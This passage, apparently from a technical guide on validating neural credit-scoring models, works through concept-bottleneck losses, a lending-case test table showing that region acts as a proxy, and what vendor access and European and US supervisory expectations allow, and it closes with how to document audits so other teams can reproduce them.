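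The losses mattered much more when the researchers added a placebo concept to the aircraft task. They reduced the share of the effect passing through the placebo from 98 to 28 percent. In a larger version of the network, mislabelling 10 percent of the training data reduced the share of the effect passing through present concepts from 97 to 72 percent, while concept accuracy hardly changed.

The necessity loss would need changing before a bank could use it. It penalises the network if switching on an absent concept changes the output. This makes sense for the aircraft and the car, where the concepts exclude one another (a plane cannot climb and dive at once). But in the lending case, adding a missed payment should raise the estimated risk, and this loss would train the network not to respond.

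### Does training on the test weaken it?

When a network is trained to pass a test, a pass may show only that it learned to satisfy that test. Rountree and colleagues reduced this risk in the aircraft and car tasks by measuring effects differently from how the training losses did. They combined concept vectors from similar held-out cases and recorded how the output changed. They didn't use the all-zero starting point or the model that had generated active concepts during training.

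Training on the losses does not automatically raise a model's score much on their measure. When they added the losses to the earlier concept model in the aircraft task, the share passing through present concepts barely changed, from 50.0 to 51.7 percent. The measure also detected the placebo's remaining effect.

But the losses and the measure cover only the step from concept vectors to output. A lending network could score perfectly on both while its "income stability" vector followed a payroll label instead of income stability. The validator should test the network with edited accounts that the developers have not seen, including accounts in which stability and the label do not match. Leakage also needs a separate test. *Towards Faithful Multimodal Concept Bottleneck Models* (2026) uses a leakage measure as a training loss, so a low value of that measure is weaker evidence of low leakage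 in its model than in one trained without that loss.

A structural guarantee avoids this problem because, if every weight is non-negative, the proof of direction covers all inputs, no matter how the developers chose the weights.

### When the drivers can be listed

A constrained model is usually the better choice if the bank can calculate its drivers or label them reliably, and if the constraint barely reduces accuracy. The bank can measure the loss in accuracy by training an unconstrained network on the same data and comparing the two. In the prostate cancer study described earlier, forcing the model to follow the directions clinicians expected left the AUC unchanged. If the bank gets a similar result, it has little reason to accept the unconstrained network, which is harder to check.

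A large gap suggests that the list of drivers is incomplete or that a constraint is wrong. To tell which, the bank can train a flexible model on the listed drivers alone. If that model also does much worse than the unconstrained network, the list is missing important information. A concept bottleneck would then probably either lose accuracy, as the yes-or-no models did on PartImageNet, or recover it through leakage.

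One compromise is to add a second, unconstrained part r(x) and limit its effect:

log-odds = constrained part + 0.025·tanh(r(x))

Since tanh lies between −1 and 1, the second part cannot change a customer's log-odds by more than 0.05. If the constrained part uses only calculated drivers, the effect of replacing the shop names with those of another region cannot exceed the documented tolerance. *In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models* (2026) treats such side channels as a route for leakage. Without the limit, the validator would have to test the second part like any other network.

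Such a small allowance will not help much if the missing information matters a lot. This is likely when the model processes free text or images, or is meant to detect new kinds of fraud, because developers cannot list in advance everything that might be useful. In these cases, the bank needs the less constrained network and the tests described earlier. It can also examine that network's most influential neurons for possible drivers. If the developers can define a possible driver and calculate it from the data, they can add it as a column and see how much of the accuracy gap it closes.

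## Deciding what the evidence permits

Suppose the bank in the lending case has decided that it needs the less constrained network, and the validator has finished the tests. Income stability has the documented effect, and part of that effect passes through a learned feature. But region also has an effect, which the documentation rules out. The validator now has to recommend whether the bank may use the network, and for which customers.

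### The lending case in one table

The validator fixed every threshold before the tests. For the claim about the network's internals, a share of 80 percent or more in one layer would count as a pass, a share below 30 percent as a failure, and anything in between as partial support. Effects are changes in the log-odds of default:

| Claim | Test | Threshold | Result | Remaining doubt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
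| Less stable income raises estimated risk by the documented amount | Raise the CV from 0.05 to 0.25 in 400 accounts | Average of 0.2 to 0.6 | Pass: 0.35 (0.32 to 0.38) | A retrained network could respond differently |
| This holds for every type of customer | Split the 400 accounts by employment | The same range in each group | Pass for salaried (0.36) and self-employed customers (0.30); undecided for seasonal workers, at 0.31 (0.14 to 0.48) | Only 12 seasonal workers |
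| The score follows stability, not the leanest month's income | Keep the CV the same and vary the leanest month | Average difference of at most 0.10 | Pass: 0.06 | Lean months may have a small effect of their own |
| The network represents stability and uses it | Hold the stability direction fixed during the edit | 80% of the effect in one layer | Partial: 60%, against 6% for random directions and 11% for scrambled labels | Adding a later layer brings the share to 80%; the rest is unexplained |
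| Region does not matter | Swap shop and branch names between regions | At most 0.05 for any customer | Fail: 0.15 on average (0.13 to 0.17), against 0.01 for the placebo | Nobody knows why region matters |

Debt burden and missed payments, the other two documented drivers, would need rows of their own.

The validator should not average these results into a single score. The documentation is correct only if all of its claims hold, so three passes on income stability cannot make up for a failure on region. The rows are also not independent. The first four rely on edits to income, so a fault in the editing program could distort several results in the same way.

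The finding on size comes directly from the scores, so the partial result on mechanism does not weaken it. The partial result does limit what the validator can conclude about accounts unlike those tested, because the unexplained part of the effect may depend on something that only resembles stability in the test accounts. The doubt about seasonal workers is easier to resolve. If their average stays near 0.31, testing about 30 of them would bring the whole interval inside the documented range.

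### Why rewriting the documentation would not make region acceptable

The developers could remove the failure in the last row by adding "Region can change the log-odds by about 0.15" to the documentation. The sentence would be true, and the network would then match its description. But the bank chose the limit of 0.05 based on what it was willing to let affect a customer's score, and correcting the documentation does not change its reasons for that choice.

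Suppose the bank refuses loans to customers whose estimated probability of default is above 5 percent. A customer's estimate would rise from 4.5 percent to about 5.2 percent if they made the same purchases at shops in the disfavoured region, so the bank would refuse them because of where they shop. Region can act as a proxy for ethnicity where members of an ethnic group live close together, so the effect may be unlawful as well as unwanted. *Make Mechanistic Interpretability Auditable* (Lan, Oozeer and colleagues, 2026) cites an early 2025 report in which the US Consumer Financial Protection Bureau described examining credit models with more than 1,000 variables for discrimination by proxy. The bureau's examiners also looked for alternative models that would discriminate less.

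The European Banking Authority's *Machine Learning for IRB Models* (2023) suggests that banks review any statistically significant non-financial variable, work out how it affects borrowers' finances, and check whether a financial variable would predict default as well or better. In the lending case, region might stand in for local unemployment. The developers could add the local unemployment rate as a column, retrain the network and see whether the effect of region disappears. Even if it did, the bank's lawyers and credit managers would still have to decide whether to judge customers by the state of their local economy.

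Swapping shop names shows that the network responds to region, but not that region predicts default once the borrower's finances are known. The test therefore would not support the developers if they argued that region improves the forecasts. The EBA did argue that distinguishing between people by credit risk would not in itself breach their fundamental rights, provided that the model works well and complies with the law.

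Correcting the documentation is the right remedy when the network's behaviour is acceptable and only the description is wrong. In the earlier example of redundant drivers, irregular income had no further effect once a customer had missed a payment. A bank could reasonably accept that behaviour and document it.

### Reject, retrain, restrict or monitor

Rejecting the network makes sense if a simpler model predicts nearly as well. The EBA recommends avoiding complexity that does not significantly improve predictions, and avoiding unstructured data, such as free text, if conventional data predicts about as well. This bank can calculate all three documented drivers from transaction amounts and dates, so the developers should first show how much accuracy the descriptions add.

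If the gain is worth keeping, the developers can retrain the network after replacing each shop name with a category such as "supermarket". The validator then needs a new test for region, because the network would no longer receive the names that the old test swapped, but the dates of regional holidays or the amounts of local taxes might still reveal where a customer lives. The validator could train a probe to read region from the new network's activations. If the probe succeeds, the validator could alter the direction it finds to see whether the score depends on region.

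Retraining may also require a supervisor's approval. Under the internal ratings-based (IRB) approach, many European banks use their own estimates of default risk to calculate how much capital they must hold. The European Banking Authority (EBA) treats a significant change in how such a model ranks borrowers as material, and banks may not split a large change into several small ones to avoid review. PwC's *The EBA streamlines supervisory approvals for IRB model changes (EBA/RTS/2026/05)* reports that the EBA is making the approval process more efficient.

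The bank could deal with the doubt about seasonal workers by restricting the network's use and scoring these workers with its existing model for now. That would not solve the problem with region, because even if the bank used the network in only one region, some customers would shop elsewhere and their scores would still depend on region. Setting a minimum on the estimated risk would not solve it either. The minimum would protect the bank when the network underestimates risk, but would not help a customer whom the network wrongly treats as risky.

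Monitoring is suitable for uncertainties but not for known failures. It also requires new accounts, because an unchanged network will give the original 400 accounts the same scores every month. Repeating the test on those accounts can show only whether the network has changed. New accounts can reveal a shift in the customers, such as a growing share of seasonal workers.

In this case, the validator should recommend that the bank keep its current model while the developers remove the effect of region. The validator should then repeat every test in the table. If the new network passes on region and does as well on income stability, the bank could use it for salaried and self-employed customers, and add seasonal workers once the validator has tested enough of them. The documentation should say that the score responds to income stability, without claiming that one internal feature accounts for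 the whole response.

### What each level of access allows

Only one row of the lending table required the network's weights. The validator could have run all the other tests by submitting accounts and reading the scores:

| Access | What a validator can establish | What remains open |
|---|---|---|
| Inputs or prompts only | The direction and size of a response, and whether a factor the validator can name exceeds its tolerance | How the network produces the response, and factors nobody thought to edit |
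| Internal activity as well | How much of an effect passes through a learned feature, and which influential neurons suggest undocumented drivers | Why the network learned them, and whether a retrained network would too |
| Training data and the right to retrain | Which proxies went together with a driver in training, how much results vary between training runs, and how often the tests catch planted faults | How the network treats kinds of customer missing from the data |

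The validator could detect the network's use of region by changing only the inputs because the documentation mentioned region. Without that mention, the validator might never have thought of swapping shop names. With internal access, the validator might have found the clue in the network's most influential neurons.

Being allowed to retrain the network would help the validator explain the failure. If the validator trains ten networks from different random starting points and region adds about 0.15 in all of them, the cause is probably the data or the design. If only two show the effect, it probably depends on the random starting point, and the developers may be able to choose a network without it. They would still need to test that network on accounts they had not used to choose it.

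### Vendor models

Banks often have the least access to models they buy. Pérez-Cruz and colleagues cite a 2024 UK survey in which half of the responding firms said they only partly understood the AI they used, because it came from third parties. Regulators have responded differently. The US guidance of 2011, since replaced, allowed banks to rely more on sensitivity tests and comparisons with other models. Japan's regulator accepts validation based on the best available information. The central bank of the United Arab Emirates is stricter and tells firms to treat a third-party model they do not fully understand as unfit for purpose.

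If the lending network belonged to a vendor, the bank could still send it pairs of edited accounts. The validator would mark the claim about representation "not tested". The claim about region would fail as before, so the bank would have the same reason not to use the network.

The test can still work if a vendor returns a risk grade instead of an exact score. Suppose each grade covers 0.5 in log-odds and scores are spread evenly within grades. An increase of 0.15 then moves 0.15/0.5, or 30 percent, of accounts up by one grade. With 400 pairs, the margin of error on that share is about 4.5 percentage points, so the validator can estimate the average effect of 0.15 to within about 0.02. If the vendor returns only "accept" or "refuse", the test needs many more accounts, because the decision can change only for those near the cutoff.

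The vendor may also update the model without telling the bank, so the validator should regularly resubmit a fixed set of accounts. If the model normally gives the same account the same score, a different score means that something has changed and the earlier findings may no longer apply. A contract can require the vendor to announce updates and keep the old version available for comparison. It can also let an independent firm run the internal tests under a confidentiality agreement, using edited accounts that the bank supplies and the vendor has not seen.

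An organization that buys a model is still responsible for it. Management Solutions' *Revised guide to internal models (EGIM)* (2025), a consultancy's summary of European Central Bank (ECB) expectations, says that banks remain fully responsible for any internal-model work they outsource, including validation, and must keep enough knowledge in-house.

### What supervisors accept

The ECB, which supervises the euro area's largest banks, must approve any internal model that such a bank uses to calculate its capital. In its guide to these models, the ECB (2025) explains how it interprets existing law and adds no new requirements. A bank may depart from what the ECB calls best practice if it complies with the law in another way. Documentation should allow a qualified outsider to understand the model and reproduce its development. The bank should also keep a register of each model's main weaknesses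 and any restrictions on its use. The doubt about seasonal workers would belong in that register.

The July 2025 edition added a section on machine learning, which the ECB (2025) said is meant to ensure that such models are adequately explainable and perform well enough to justify their complexity. According to Management Solutions, banks must justify their risk drivers, and validators must examine how randomness in training affects the results. Banks should also assess their explanation tools at least once a year. This expectation fits the evidence from models with planted shortcuts, where some tools highlighted the same signal whether or not the model used it. The ECB revised the guide again in June 2026, but Management Solutions' *Updates to the supervisory guides on internal models (EGIM, EGAM and EGMA)* reports that the expectations on machine learning remain in place.

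The EBA's recommendations come closest to a driver test. A bank should analyse how each driver relates to the output with everything else held fixed, measure the driver's overall weight, and check that the relationship makes economic sense. It should then summarise the main drivers in a document the model's users can understand. The first three rows of the lending table would supply much of this analysis for income stability. The analyses need only inputs and outputs, so a bank could complete them without examining any learned features.

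These recommendations are not binding. The EBA (2023) reported broad support for them in its consultation, which drew only 14 responses, and promised to amend them if necessary as the technology developed. In February 2026 the EBA (2026) opened a wider discussion about simplifying the IRB rules, including combining them and harmonising some testing requirements. The recommendations could therefore change, so a bank should check their status before relying on them.

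Pérez-Cruz and colleagues go further than either authority in accepting models that banks cannot fully explain. Their paper, written for the Financial Stability Institute, part of the Bank for International Settlements, gives their own views. They point out that current explanation methods can be inaccurate, unstable and misleading. They also find it ironic that, under existing guidelines, a model that is hard to explain gets a higher risk rating and therefore faces stricter requirements, including the requirement to explain it.

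They propose a conditional waiver that would let a supervisor allow a complex model that falls somewhat short on explanation if it performs clearly and significantly better than simpler ones. In return, the bank would have to test the model's stability often, keep people involved in decisions and be ready to stop using the model at short notice. For capital calculations, supervisors could limit such models to certain types of loan, or set a stricter floor on the capital requirements they produce. The lending network would be a poor candidate until the developers had dealt with region, because that is a known fault and the waiver is meant for models that are hard to explain.

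In the United States, the April 2026 guidance largely lets the bank choose its tests. The OCC's November framework for examiners is less applicable to a network like this one, but it usefully allows examiners to rank systems by the consequences of failure and the amount of human oversight instead of by technical sophistication. By that standard, a simple program that can make payments may need stronger controls than an advanced model that drafts internal notes. A network that decides who gets a loan would rank high even if the bank could explain it well.

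### Should banks test outcomes instead of explaining models?

Some in the industry would put less weight on explanation. *Applying model risk management guidance to artificial intelligence/ machine learning-based risk models*, a white paper, argues that AI models are not inherently riskier than conventional ones, and that banks should prioritize robust, ongoing testing over explainability. It also recommends adapting documentation standards to third-party models.

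The argument is strong if "explainability" means attribution scores or a model's stated reasons. Both can omit a factor that a direct test would reveal. A vendor can also allow tests without revealing how its model works.

It is much weaker if "testing" means only comparing forecasts with later outcomes. Suppose region raises the estimated probability of default from 5 to 5.8 percent for 2,000 customers whose true risk is 5 percent. The network predicts about 115 defaults, and about 100 occur. Chance alone could produce a gap of up to 20, so a back-test would probably miss the error. To have an 80 percent chance of detecting it, the bank would need about 7,000 such customers and, if the forecasts cover one year, would have to wait a year for the outcomes. The validator found the effect by editing 400 accounts, without waiting for outcomes. If region did predict default, the back-test would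 show no error, but that would not settle whether the bank should use region.

Lan and colleagues answer a similar objection from interpretability researchers who think practical success is enough evidence. They argue that someone still has to define success and check that the test cases resemble the conditions in which people will use the model. A bank can accept the industry's preference for testing as long as the tests include changes to individual drivers and cases in which drivers and their proxies diverge. Tests of the network's internals are worth the extra effort when the bank wants to make a claim about mechanism or needs leads on undocumented drivers.

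### What another team needs to repeat the test

Two teams can examine the same network correctly and still get results that can't be directly compared. Lan and colleagues describe two peer-reviewed studies that gave contradictory accounts of how a network performed a task. A third study found that both were partly right, but that their methods were too different to compare the results directly.

They also describe an invented audit of a medical model that decides whether a patient's symptoms are urgent. The original researchers copied the model's internal activity between cases and measured how much the probability of the word "urgent" rose. The auditors found that the data were sound and could reproduce the results, but the measure was wrong. If a change raises "urgent" from 30 to 36 percent and "not urgent" from 50 to 60 percent, the rise in "urgent" looks like success, although the ratio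 between the two answers has not changed. When the auditors compared the two answers directly, several supposedly important components had little effect or the opposite effect.

A validation report should therefore contain enough detail for another team to recalculate the results and question the choices behind them:

| What to record | In the lending case |
|---|---|
| Claim and decision rule | The documented sentence, the range of 0.2 to 0.6, and the date when the validator fixed it |
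| Exact network | Version, code, training data and its order, and random seeds |
| Test cases | How the validator chose the 400 accounts, both versions of each, and any edits discarded |
| Internal change | The layer, how the validator found the direction, the replacement values, and anything else held fixed |
| Measure | Log-odds, with the formula for the 60 percent share |
| Controls | The placebo edits, random directions and scrambled labels, with their results |
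| Full results | The effect for each customer, failed attempts and undecided claims |
| Limits | Too few seasonal workers, and the unexplained part of the effect |

The choice of measure also matters in credit models. The same change in log-odds moves the probability of default by different amounts for different customers, so the average change in percentage points depends heavily on which customers are in the sample.

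Transaction histories are confidential, so outsiders may not be able to see the test accounts. The bank can give the full record to a second internal team and publish synthetic accounts with the same edits.

The second team should first rerun the original code on the original accounts to check the calculations. It should then edit 400 different accounts, because rerunning the code would not reveal a mistake in choosing the first sample. If the two samples come from the same population, their average effects should differ by no more than about 0.04 in 95 percent of such comparisons. A second average of 0.25 would still be inside the documented range, but the teams would have to find out why it was so far from 0.35 before the bank relied on either figure. Lan and colleagues also recommend trying other measures and kinds of edit. They warn that passing one audit does not make a finding reliable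 in every respect, and that nobody should trust an audit system, including their own, until people have tested and refined it in practice.
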